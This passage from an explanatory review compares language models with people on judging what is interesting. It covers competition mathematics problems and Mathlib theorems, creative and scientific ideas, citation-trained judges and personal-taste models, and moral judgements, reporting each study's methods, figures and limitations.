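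The same four reasoning models wrote short chains of reasoning about problems they went on to rate as dull, and longer ones about those they rated as interesting. Mishra and colleagues suggest that reasoning length could serve as a proxy for interest, but it may reflect difficulty instead, since the models also wrote more about problems they considered hard. The link with interest disappeared for Olympiad problems, where all the reasoning was long.

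### The spread of ratings

The models did worse at matching how ratings varied between people. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between each model's ratings of a problem and people's ratings, at two temperatures. The last column gives the squared correlation between interest and difficulty. The first row compares people with each other.

| Rater | Distance at temperature 1 | Distance at temperature 0.3 | Interest and difficulty |
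|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.5 | – | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.4 | 19.0 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 | 18.5 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21.1 | 21.4 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | – | 0.86 |
| o3 | 21.9 | – | 0.96 |

Mistral 7B was the only model whose range of uncertainty overlapped with the human one. Much of this match came from the temperature setting, since the model's distance from the human answers rose from 12.4 to 19.0 when the researchers lowered the temperature to 0.3. A small model that answers erratically can produce a spread of answers similar to that of people without having learned which problems people disagree about.

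Mishra and colleagues also mixed the answers of several models. They tried every combination of the twelve, more than 4,000 in all, and compared 30 answers drawn from each mix with people's ratings. The best mix, o3 with the three Mistral models, had a distance of 9.07, and the worst, o3 with GPT-5, had a distance of 20.6. On its own, o3 did worst of all the models, but it was in all of the three best mixes and all of the three worst. A model with poor ratings can still improve a mix if its ratings fall where the other models' ratings don't.

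With 4,000 mixes and only 18 problems, the best mix could easily have won by luck. The researchers therefore repeatedly chose a mix using four fifths of the problems and tested it on the rest, where the average distance was 9.13. The winning mix changed between rounds, so the result supports mixing in general rather than any particular mix.

A distance of 9.13 is a slightly worse match than the human figure of 9.5 suggests, because the human figure compares groups of about 15, and chance differences between two groups shrink as the groups grow. If 30 answers came from exactly the same distribution as 30 people's ratings, the distance would be closer to 7. The study did not test whether any model can predict one person's ratings, and a similar distribution of answers does not show that it can.

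### Reasons for finding a problem interesting

In a separate survey, one of the researchers asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad what makes a problem interesting. The contestants rated eleven properties, such as an elegant solution or a surprising result, on four levels from "not important" to "very important". For every property, their answers covered all four levels. Most models, prompted 50 times each, used only one or two levels for a given property. Only Mistral 7B and Mistral 24B reproduced the contestants' answers well.

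Each contestant also rated four past problems and ticked reasons for the ratings. The most common reasons were a simple and elegant statement, a solution that needs no sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution. But most problems had only one or two raters, too few to check whether models and people find a particular problem interesting for the same reasons. The weak match on reasons is therefore largely another failure to reproduce the spread of opinion, since the contestants held many views about what matters in a problem while most models gave nearly the same answer every time.

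### Problems that models wrote themselves

Someone who uses a model to find interesting problems will often want it to write them too. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 30 competition problems each: Mistral 7B, o3 and Qwen 235B Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba. They removed 12 problems that had no proper answer, all written by Mistral 7B. Thirty new participants, who did not know that models had written the problems, then rated 24 problems from the project. Fifteen people rated each problem.

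The average ratings were 59 for Mistral 7B's problems, 62 for o3's and 63 for Qwen's, and the differences were not statistically significant. The highest-rated problem, with an average of 82.6, was to count the four-digit numbers whose odd-position digits have the same sum as their even-position digits. A problem to find the fifteenth number whose digits add up to 10 averaged only 43.5. The participants did not rate a matching set of competition problems written by people, so these averages cannot show whether people write more interesting problems than the models do.

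The models' judgements matched people's much less closely on these new problems than on the human-written ones. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, had a correlation of 0.34 with people's average ratings, which could easily be due to chance, while the best correlation on the human-written problems was about 0.88. The models that had matched people best on the human-written problems showed no sign of doing better than the others on the new ones.

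Mishra and colleagues suggest that models write different kinds of problems from people. They found some support for this: when they used an embedding model to turn the problems into numbers, the two kinds formed separate clusters. Noise in the ratings must also have lowered the correlation. With 15 raters per problem, most of the published averages have an uncertainty range 20 to 30 points wide, so even a perfect judge would have correlated less well with them than in the main study.

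### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff's study of theorems avoids the problem of small samples by using choices that mathematicians had already made. His Mathlib data cover 237,115 theorems, of which contributors had listed 3,205 as main results of their files. He also used theorems on four curated lists and theorems that the community had named. These choices reveal interest only under an assumption that he calls monotone selection:

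$$P(c \text{ singles out } x) = F_c\big(I_c(x)\big).$$

Here $I_c(x)$ is how interesting theorem $x$ is to evaluator $c$, and $F_c$ is some strictly increasing function. More interesting theorems must therefore have a higher chance of selection, though the chance can be small. If contributors list one in 200 of the routine theorems and one in ten of the fascinating ones, we can learn little about a theorem from a single choice, but over thousands of choices the selected theorems will tend to be the more interesting ones. The choices can show which theorems are more interesting, but not by how much.

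Gangloff describes several ways in which the assumption can fail. Mathematicians may name or cite a result because its author is famous or found it first. A course may include a theorem because it is easy to prove in class, and a dull technical lemma may get many citations because other proofs need it. An interesting result in a paper that hardly anyone reads may never be singled out. He replies that these distortions affect different kinds of choice, so a pattern that appears in main results, curated lists and names alike probably has another cause. That is a reasonable defence against distortions that affect only one kind of choice, but it does not help if mathematicians single out important results for all three purposes, whether or not they find them interesting.

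The judge's prompt has the same ambiguity, because it defined how interesting a result is as how "significant or central" working mathematicians would consider it. The scale ran from 0 for a routine technical lemma to 9 for a famous landmark theorem. The study therefore compares two measures of a result's standing within mathematics, and is weaker evidence about what a mathematician would enjoy learning or want to pursue next.

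The judge was Qwen2.5 32B, an Alibaba model from 2024. Gangloff gave it each theorem's statement with the name removed and used its expected score. He compared it with measurable features of the proof as well as the statement. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a singled-out theorem above another from the same field of mathematics.

| How mathematicians singled out the theorem | Judge | Features | Both |
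|---|---|---|---|
| Main result of its file | 0.759 | 0.783 | 0.813 |
| On a curated list | 0.814 | 0.833 | 0.871 |
| Has a name | 0.767 | 0.830 | 0.844 |

Combining the judge with the features beat using either alone in every row, so the two capture partly different information. But main results are rare, and at 0.813, a main result in a field with 10,000 other theorems would rank below nearly 1,900 of them on average.

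### Knowledge of the canon

When the judge was also given the proof, it did clearly better than the features on curated lists (0.820 against 0.775 on the theorems Gangloff tested this way). Its lead was about the same on all four lists, and it had no lead on named theorems. Gangloff argues that if the judge had simply memorized famous statements, it should have led on named theorems, and its lead should have been largest on lists of landmark theorems and absent on the list for an undergraduate curriculum. He concludes that the judge has learned the canon, meaning the results that mathematicians teach, survey and list as landmarks.

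The test doesn't cleanly separate these explanations, because undergraduate theorems appear in many textbooks and lecture notes, so a model may have memorised them too. Either way, the advantage comes from what people have already written about a result, which a system looking for new mathematics can't count on having.

Gangloff also used Mathlib's history to test whether the judge could predict which theorems curators would later add to the lists. It scored between 0.845 and 0.891 at four dates, compared with 0.802 to 0.853 for the features. But most of the additions were classical results, such as Roth's theorem on evenly spaced numbers, which mathematicians had admired for decades before anyone formalised them. The judge could therefore predict these additions without being able to identify interesting new results.

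### Definitions and close variants

The judge did little better than chance on definitions, scoring 0.549 at picking out the ones that contributors had listed as main definitions. Form and later use were both better guides to which ones were listed. A definition can be short and unremarkable and still make a whole theory possible. Its text doesn't contain the theorems that people will prove with it, so the judge has little evidence of its importance. Form has the same limitation, and it didn't improve Gangloff's prediction of later use once he knew how often contributors were using each definition in July 2024.

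Choosing between close variants of the same theorem was also hard. For each of 1,467 singled-out theorems, a language model wrote special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial variations, and Gangloff kept those that a program could prove. After he set aside the trivial variations, the judge ranked the original first in 45% of the groups, compared with the 26% expected from guessing. This was better than chance, but the judge still ranked a variant first more often than the original.

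At first, the features seemed to do much better, scoring 62%. That score came mainly from how predictable a statement was given the text before it in its file. Mathematicians write that text to lead up to the theorem they have chosen, so it helps reveal which statement is the original. With this clue removed and the trivial variations restored, the features put the original first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing. Even that small advantage seemed to come from patterns in how the model wrote the variants.

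The variant test has its own weaknesses. Nobody asked mathematicians whether the variants were duller, and a good generalisation might be more interesting than the original. Qwen2.5 32B both wrote and judged the variants, so it may have favoured its own style. It also scored each version separately. Comparing the versions with one another, as Gangloff himself recommends, might have produced better choices.

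### Papers the judge could not have read

A judge might recognise a paper's main result because the paper was in its training data. To test this, Gangloff collected 1,418 mathematics papers that appeared between November 2025 and August 2026, after the judge's release. In this test, a result counted as singled out if the paper's introduction stated it. The judge scored 0.702 on these papers and 0.674 on papers from 2010 to 2018 in the same fields, so it can perform this well without having seen the papers in training.

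This doesn't rule out that memory helps a little. Both the judge and the features scored better on new papers, which Gangloff attributes to the older files often being incomplete. The judge's lead over the features fell from 0.148 on older papers to 0.112 on new ones. Cleaner files could explain this, because the features depend on the proofs and would gain the most. But the lead would also narrow if the judge had benefited slightly from having read the older papers.

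The judge was worse at predicting which results later papers would cite by number, scoring 0.591. Knowing only whether the authors had stated the result in their introduction and whether they had called it a theorem or a lemma gave a score of 0.625. A research tool that ranks the results of existing papers should therefore use the authors' emphasis before using a model.

These findings come from a single-author preprint. Gangloff used AI tools to help with the code, experiments and drafting. He also tried a larger judge, Llama 3.1 70B, and its judgements mostly matched those of the smaller one. Both models date from 2024, so current models may score differently.

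### Stories, inventions and metaphors

Other studies have tested models on qualities related to interest. In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel had models rate 1,056 short stories for six qualities, including surprise and engagement. The study is now mainly of historical value because it used GPT-3.5 and models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which, ignoring ties, is the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

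In a study by Chhun and colleagues, the best model's ratings of single stories had a correlation of 0.25 with people's average ratings, which means it ordered about five in eight pairs of stories as people did. The correlation rose to 0.70 when the ratings were averaged to rank the programs that had written the stories. A single person's ratings reached 0.73 on the same task. The correlation was higher for programs because averaging cancels many of a judge's errors about individual stories, and because some programs wrote far worse stories than others. A model could therefore identify the best program even if its ratings of individual stories were too unreliable to identify the best one.

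When the models were given the same detailed guidelines as the human raters, they tended to agree less with people. The models were much more consistent with themselves than people were with one another. People agreed least when rating surprise.

*How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people at judging the originality of solutions to practical problems, such as helping people with learning impairments to remember information. Science and engineering students had proposed the solutions, and at least three trained raters had already scored each one for originality. Ratings by GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, correlated with those scores at 0.60 and 0.67, rising to 0.74 and 0.76 after the models saw three scored examples. Ratings by new human raters with degrees in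 science or engineering correlated at 0.44 without the examples and 0.47 with them.

The models were therefore better than one new rater at predicting the experts' combined score. But they barely distinguished between the qualities that make an idea original. Laverghetta and colleagues also asked how clever each solution was, how rare it was, and how far it was from everyday ideas. In people's ratings, these qualities correlated with one another and with originality at 0.45 to 0.67. In the models' ratings, some of them correlated with originality at up to 0.99 once the models had seen the examples. Random error in individual human ratings explains some of the difference, but ratings this highly correlated can't separate a clever use of a common tool from a rare but clumsy idea. The reasoning models in the mathematics study also distinguished poorly between interest and difficulty.

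In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o to rate 687 Italian and English metaphors on how familiar they were, how easy they were to understand and how readily they brought an image to mind. The models' ratings correlated with people's, and the larger models generally did better, but agreement on familiarity was weaker for metaphors that draw heavily on the senses or on movement.

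The models' ratings also predicted how quickly people responded to the metaphors and how strongly their brains reacted, about as well as human ratings did. The ratings did not measure interest, and some of the human ratings were online before the models' training ended. Still, a similar test could compare a model's judgements of interest with how long people choose to spend on something, without relying only on what people say about themselves.

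### Which items models judge well

Across these studies, models do best when the items differ a great deal and the aim is to predict people's average judgement. They can rank a competition problem above an addition sum, or a landmark theorem above a routine lemma. They do worse at ranking two versions of the same theorem. GPT-4o's choices between photographs fit this pattern, since it matched people much better on pairs where people agreed with one another.

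Some of this follows from how correlation works. Suppose a model's rating is people's average rating plus an unrelated error. If the averages have a standard deviation of $\sigma_I$ and the errors one of $\sigma_E$, the correlation between the model and people is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_I}{\sqrt{\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_E^2}}.$$

With an error of 12 points and items whose averages vary by 20 points, the correlation is $20/\sqrt{544} \approx 0.86$. Removing the obviously dull and obviously brilliant items, so that the rest vary by only 5 points, lowers the same model's correlation to $5/13 \approx 0.38$. The correlation falls because the model's error is still 12 points, which is now larger than the differences it has to detect.

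Definitions are harder to judge because the text lacks the information a judge needs, so reading more carefully can't fully solve the problem. This matters for automated discovery because systems often propose new concepts and many variations on one idea, the kinds of item on which Gangloff's judge was weakest. A model can usefully filter out sums like 28 + 13, but choosing among the good candidates that remain still requires people or, for a new definition, time to see what others do with it.

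## How well models match researchers on which ideas are worth pursuing

Scientists choosing a project compare ideas that mostly sound reasonable, long before anyone knows how they will turn out. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) asked 110 research group leaders, who regularly make such choices, to rate ideas that a model had written for them. All of them worked at the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, and 104 were in the natural sciences.

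The SciMuse system gave GPT-4 the titles of recent papers by a group leader and by an unnamed colleague, and GPT-4 proposed a joint project. For two thirds of the ideas, SciMuse also supplied a pair of concepts to combine. The concepts came from a graph of 123,128 scientific terms, which links two terms if they appear together in the title or abstract of any of 58 million papers. Half of the pairs were random, and the other half were ones that a separate program predicted would attract citations. Each group leader rated 48 ideas from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting).

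The 4,451 ratings averaged 2.40. About 37% of the ideas got the lowest rating, and 25% got a 4 or 5. Using the graph did not raise the ratings. Ideas averaged 2.41 without supplied concepts, 2.45 with random pairs of concepts and 2.35 with pairs chosen for expected citations.

Gu and Krenn take a high rating to mean that an idea deserves further thought, not that the scientist would spend time or money on it.

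### Predicting the ratings

Gu and Krenn tried to predict which ideas would get a 4 or 5, using the 2,996 rated ideas that came with a concept pair. In one method, they trained a small neural network on three quarters of the ratings. Its inputs were measurements from the graph, such as how many links a concept has and how far apart the two researchers' fields are, and did not include the text of the idea. On new ideas, the network ranked a highly rated idea above a lower-rated one with probability 0.632, where 0.5 is chance.

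The other method used no ratings. GPT-4o read two ideas and the titles of papers by the two people who would rate the ideas, then predicted which would get the higher rating. The Elo system from chess, which moves points from the loser to the winner, turned about 22,000 of these comparisons into a ranking. GPT-4o scored 0.674, better than the trained network, and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.604.

Both methods were more useful at the top of the ranking than these scores suggest. Only 24% of the ideas had a high rating, but the share among the top five was 49% for the network and 46% for GPT-4o. A scientist with time to read five ideas would find about two interesting, compared with about one if the five were picked at random.

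Some of this success may come from predicting how generously a person rates instead of how interesting an idea is. Some group leaders give higher ratings than others, and the network was trained and tested on ratings from the same people. GPT-4o compared ideas meant for different readers, so it could gain by guessing which reader would be more enthusiastic. Scoring the predictions separately for each person would remove this effect. Each idea also had only one rater, so the noise ceiling (the best score possible given the inconsistency in ratings) is unknown, and 0.674 could be close to it or far below it.

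### Training a judge on citations

Ratings from senior scientists are expensive, but citations already exist for millions of papers. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used them to train one model to judge research and another to propose it:

1. A program pairs papers from the same subfield and a similar date. It keeps a pair if one paper has at least eight more citations than the other and the other has at most 70% as many. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.
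2. A language model reads both titles, abstracts and dates, reasons in writing and names the paper it expects to have more citations. It answers each question several times, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The result is called Scientific Judge.
3. A second model, Scientific Thinker, reads a paper and writes several ideas for follow-up research. The judge compares every idea with every other.
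4. Each idea earns a reward equal to the share of comparisons it won, and training makes the ideas with higher rewards more likely.

If there are $G$ ideas, and $s(i,j)$ is 1 when idea $i$ beats idea $j$ and 0 otherwise, the reward for idea $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(i,j).$$

With eight ideas, one that beats six of the other seven earns $6/7 \approx 0.86$.

Tong and colleagues tested the judge on 1,000 new pairs with wider gaps in citations. An answer counted as correct only if the judge named the right paper with the pair shown in either order, so random guessing would score 25% and always naming the first paper would score zero. The table gives the accuracy of two Alibaba models before and after training. The models in the mathematics and physics rows trained only on computer science papers.

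| Test | Qwen3 4B before | Qwen3 4B after | Qwen3 30B before | Qwen3 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 58.1% | 77.3% | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, after the training data end | 64.7% | 80.9% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Mathematics, trained on computer science | 71.1% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Physics, trained on computer science | 51.8% | 60.6% | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 65.3% | 79.4% | 76.8% | 88.5% |
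| Online attention to papers | 70.5% | 82.6% | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Training helped in every row. The gains also held for papers that appeared after the original models were released, so they can't come from the judge having read those papers in pretraining. But GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without this training, and the trained 30B model's lead of about one point could be due to chance. Training on citations therefore brought a small model up to the level of a much stronger general one, but not clearly above it.

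The evidence for the idea generator is weaker. Three other language models decided by majority vote which of two ideas had more potential impact. They preferred the trained 30B generator's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the generator was trained with rewards from a judge that had no citation training, its ideas were still preferred 73.0% of the time. Much of the improvement therefore came from training against a language model's preferences and did not require citation data. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no scientists rated the ideas and nobody carried them out.

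### Do citations measure interest, value or visibility?

Tong and colleagues define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and impact as expected citations. They defend this with David Hume's argument that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Citations are an odd kind of verdict, though, because they can reflect how useful or well known a result is instead of how interesting it is, as Gangloff noted about theorems. Authors also cite papers to criticise them.

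Training raised the accuracy of both Qwen3 models by 8 to 12 percentage points on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, and on 245 pairs matched by topic. The models must therefore have used some information from the papers' content, rather than only recognising famous laboratories or fashionable topics.

The tests on other measures do not show what that information was. The judge could predict conference reviewers' scores, which suggests that it learned something about value, since reviewers assess a paper's quality. But it predicted online attention almost as well, as would be expected if it had learned about visibility. Neither test separates the two, because good papers often get more attention. In an example that Tong and colleagues publish, the judge's reasoning referred to the topic, its practical relevance and "citation momentum".

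The test on later papers also covers only a short period. In July 2026, Tong and colleagues counted citations to papers from 2025, the oldest of which were about a year and a half old. A judge can do well on this test by predicting early attention, even if it undervalues work that takes ten years to get noticed.

Interest seems to be the least likely of the three. In Gu and Krenn's study, ideas based on concepts with high expected citations got slightly lower ratings than ideas based on random pairs. The difference was just under two standard errors, so it may be due to chance. But several features of the graph showed a similar pattern. For example, ideas based on concepts with more past citations had higher expected citations but lower ratings. A heavily cited concept is often broad and familiar, so an idea built on it may contain little that is new to a specialist.

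A judge trained on citations is therefore best understood as predicting which work other scientists will soon use or notice. Its predictions could help someone decide what to read, but a funder looking for good ideas that the field has neglected would need a different judge.

### Learning one researcher's taste

A single model that judges ideas for all researchers gives them all the same ranking, but Gangloff's study of theorems found that individual mathematicians have stable tastes of their own. Two projects from 2026 tried to learn what a particular researcher prefers, one from thousands of ratings per person and the other from 15 comparisons.

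In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD students each rate 2,000 model-written ideas from −2 to 2. The ideas answered 400 real requests for research suggestions, five per request. For each student, the researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model to predict the ratings, then tested how often it ranked two ideas for the same request in the same order as the student.

| Reward model trained on the ratings of | Accuracy for student 1 | Accuracy for student 2 |
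|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Student 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Each student's own reward model did best, but the other student's came close, with gaps of 1.9 and 5.3 points. These gaps are probably slightly too large, because Gu and colleagues saved several versions of each reward model during training and kept the one that did best on its own student's ratings, using the same 80 requests that supplied the figures in the table. They did not train a model on both students' combined ratings, which would have been a fairer shared judge. The difference between people and language models was larger. A reward model trained on Haiku's ratings did worse than chance for the second student, although it also received a literature review that the students' reward models did not.

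Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a small idea generator. The two students each compared 30 pairs of ideas, one from their own generator and one from GPT-4.1, without knowing which was which. They preferred their own generator's idea in 19 and 17 pairs, or 36 of 60 in total, which could easily be luck. Neither student compared the two personal generators, so the test doesn't show that either student's own generator suited them better than the other student's. When GPT-5.6 Terra, Haiku and a Google model replaced the students, each preferred its own generator to those of the other two. Language models' preferences are probably easier to learn because their ratings are more consistent.

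Few scientists would rate 2,000 ideas. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to each compare just 15 pairs of proposals for training and 10 for testing. Fifteen answers are too few to teach a model to recognise a novel proposal, so the system learns to assess proposals beforehand and uses the answers only to learn what each researcher cares about.

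A language model scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. A second model then uses evidence that emerged later, such as follow-up work and citations (the "privileged hindsight" of the title), to rewrite the scoring guidelines where the first model went wrong. A check rejects any revision that gives away how a project turned out, and the scoring model is given only what was known when the proposal was written.

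The system then predicts whether someone prefers proposal A to proposal B from the differences between their scores:

$$U = \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k\,\big(s_k(A) - s_k(B)\big) + \text{adjustments from rules}.$$

Here, $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is how much that criterion matters. A positive $U$ means the person should prefer A. Suppose A scores two points higher on novelty, B scores two points higher on generality, and their other scores are equal. With weights of 0.3 for novelty and 0.5 for generality, $U = 0.6 - 1.0 = -0.4$, so the system picks B. If a researcher's answers raise the weight on novelty to 0.8, $U$ becomes $0.6$ and the system picks A. The rules cover preferences that apply only to certain kinds of proposal. The system keeps a personal rule only if it improves predictions of that person's other answers.

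Before it receives any personal answers, the system uses shared weights and rules derived from the judgements of several language models that had access to the later evidence. The shared judge therefore reflects how language models assess the field.

The score was the share of test pairs that the system got right in both orders, with more weight on pairs where the researcher was confident. The shared judge scored 0.680 and the personal version 0.693, a gain that amounts to about one of the 70 test pairs. Changing the personal weights without adding rules gave no gain (0.679). GPT-5.5 scored 0.479 when given the 15 comparisons in its prompt, so nearly all of the system's advantage over prompting came from the shared part. Starting from Scientific Judge instead of Fan and colleagues' own shared judge lowered the final score to 0.644.

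Two of the researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, so the small gain doesn't mean that they all had the same taste. On each of those pairs, a shared judge has to be wrong about one of the two researchers. Fifteen comparisons may be too few to learn such differences reliably.

Fan and colleagues also let 20 researchers explore proposals in a working system. It showed them pairs of proposals, one from the personal ranking and one from the same language model reading the researcher's history directly. When researchers engaged more with one proposal in a pair, it was the personal ranking's 68% of the time. The system is therefore useful, but this comparison didn't include the shared ranking, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from personal taste.

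### Comparing proposals with what a field publishes

A model that can rank other people's ideas may still propose poor ones. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models' proposals instead of their ratings. Six language models searched the literature available at the end of 2025 in four fields: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. They wrote more than 90,000 proposals in all, which the study compared with the papers that people in the same fields published between January and August 2026.

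They measured the overlap in cited literature by dividing the number of sources that two documents share by the number that at least one of them cites. If a paper cites 20 sources, a proposal cites 10 and they share five, the overlap is $5/25 = 0.2$. A program finds the closest proposal for each paper and the closest paper for each proposal, averages the overlaps for each set of matches, and combines the two averages into a score that is high only if both are high.

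To compare ideas, a language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model decides whether a paper and a proposal match under each heading. Rarer matches count for more. If a share $p$ of human papers match a similar human paper under a heading, that heading has a weight of $-\log_2 p$. The weight is 1 if half of the papers match and 4 if a sixteenth do.

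Researchers in the same field don't match one another closely either. The 2026 papers scored only 16% to 21% on citations and 11% to 14% on ideas when compared with each other, and Zhong and colleagues use these scores as the human level. The models averaged about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas, and no model reached half of it on either measure in any field.

A set of 300 proposals has fewer chances to match a paper than a literature of several thousand papers. Zhong and colleagues therefore had two of the models write as many proposals as there were papers, up to 17 times more than the original set. The scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

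Models' proposals matched human papers on problem and motivation much more often than on approach and plan. In one case, human researchers dealt with slow data transfers by retraining the part of a network that chooses which components to use. The model's proposal kept the network unchanged and predicted which components it would need next. Both approaches are sensible, and the comparison can't show which is better.

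### Is it bad taste to depart from the field?

A proposal that nobody published in 2026 might be a poor idea or a good one that the field has overlooked. To find out, Zhong and colleagues asked eleven experienced reviewers to assess 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without telling them the source of each. Half of the documents in each group had a match in the other. The table gives average scores out of 100.

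| Documents | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a matching proposal | 74.5 | 69.0 | 50.0 |
| Proposals with a matching paper | 66.2 | 54.2 | 39.2 |
| Papers without a match | 76.3 | 72.4 | 49.0 |
| Proposals without a match | 61.5 | 46.6 | 37.9 |

Reviewers expected the unmatched proposals to succeed least often. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these proposals are weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities. The evidence supports this for the average proposal, but not strongly. The two groups were only 1.3 points apart in overall rating. They were 7.6 points apart in expected success, but with 48 proposals in each group, part of that gap may be chance.

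The reviewers could also often tell where a document came from. They labelled the document as AI-generated in 86% of reviews of proposals and 39% of reviews of papers, so a low opinion of AI-written research could have affected their scores. The papers had another advantage, because ideas that fail when carried out seldom become papers, while the proposals had not been tested this way.

The differences between models are stronger evidence against treating a match with the field as a sign of good taste. Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model from 2025, matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave it by far the lowest overall rating of the six models, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and got the highest rating, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5.

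IdeaTaste therefore gives good evidence that models propose different research from people, and some evidence that the models' proposals are worse. It does not show whether the same models could pick the best ideas from a list. Zhong and colleagues doubt they could do so reliably, citing other studies in which models used as judges disagreed with experts about novelty and judged unsound ideas to be sound.

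### When someone carries the ideas out

Models often look as good as people when ideas are rated before being carried out. In a later revision of their study, Gu and Krenn asked seven PhD students to write ideas from the same information that SciMuse gives to GPT-4. They had ten minutes per idea. Six group leaders rated the students' and models' ideas without knowing who had written them. The students' ideas averaged 2.47, GPT-4's 2.50 and GPT-5.2's 2.58, too close to show a real difference. The students had no access to books or the internet, while the models could draw on what they had learned in pretraining.

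Chenglei Si and colleagues found a clearer advantage for a model in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Gu and Krenn report that 79 reviewers, mostly PhD students in computer science, rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. Si and colleagues then ran a second study, with 43 participants, to see what happened when people carried out such ideas. The model's initial advantage narrowed, according to Zhong and colleagues.

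A written idea can seem to offer a large improvement even if the method doesn't work, the data don't exist or a simpler method would do as well. These problems show up when someone carries out the idea. The reviewers in IdeaTaste saw a similar weakness before anyone had run an experiment. The models' proposals were only 4 points behind the human papers on presentation, but 20 points behind on expected success.

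Model judges face the same difficulty as human reviewers, since they also see only the description of an idea. Fan and colleagues cite Si's second study as evidence that a language model's overall judgement of an idea doesn't always predict the quality of the finished research. A judge could match scientists' ratings perfectly and still share their mistakes about which projects will work. Correcting those mistakes requires results from ideas that people or machines have carried out, including those rated low.

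## How well models stand in for people's moral judgements and opinions

Researchers can test an idea by carrying it out, but to check a predicted opinion they have to ask the people who might hold it. This is slow and expensive, so some psychologists and pollsters have begun to experiment with simulated respondents, which are language models prompted to answer as a particular person would, based on a description of that person or an interview with them.

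### A correlation of 0.95

An early result raised hopes that models could stand in for people's moral judgements. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's average ratings. The scenarios came from five published papers and included stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. After GPT-3.5 was given 16 example scenarios, its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's. In one of the five datasets, the correlation was above 0.93 for every gender and age group. The researchers had doubted that a model could do this, and they checked that GPT-3.5 had not simply memorised the scenarios.

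As with the mathematics problems, the correlation is high partly because the items range widely. The same errors would give a lower correlation among acts that people rate similarly.

GPT-3.5's judgements also differed from people's in some cases. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues suggest that models struggle when intuitions compete, as loyalty and good sportsmanship do in the coaches' case.

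Matthew Grizzard and colleagues later compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good or neutral acts as better. One model used only nine distinct scores and the other 16, while people's averages took 57 values. An average over hundreds of people can take more values than a single score, which partly explains the gap, but a model still can't rank acts to which it gives the same score.

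In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight studies with four models, including GPT-4, and found that how closely the models' answers matched people's varied from study to study.

### When one word changes

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether this agreement holds when a scenario's meaning changes. They rewrote 30 of Dillion and colleagues' scenarios to change the meaning while keeping most of the words. A group of 374 people rated either the original or the rewritten versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The table shows four examples.

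| Act (original / rewritten) | People, original | GPT-4o mini, original | People, rewritten | GPT-4o mini, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame / shave him | −2.94 | −3.90 | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 | −3.96 | 1.24 | −1.59 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour / mosquito | −2.36 | −3.47 | 1.22 | −3.28 |

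All four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. Rewording the scenarios changed people's average ratings by 2.20 points and GPT-4o mini's by only 0.42. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, did no better than the original Llama model.

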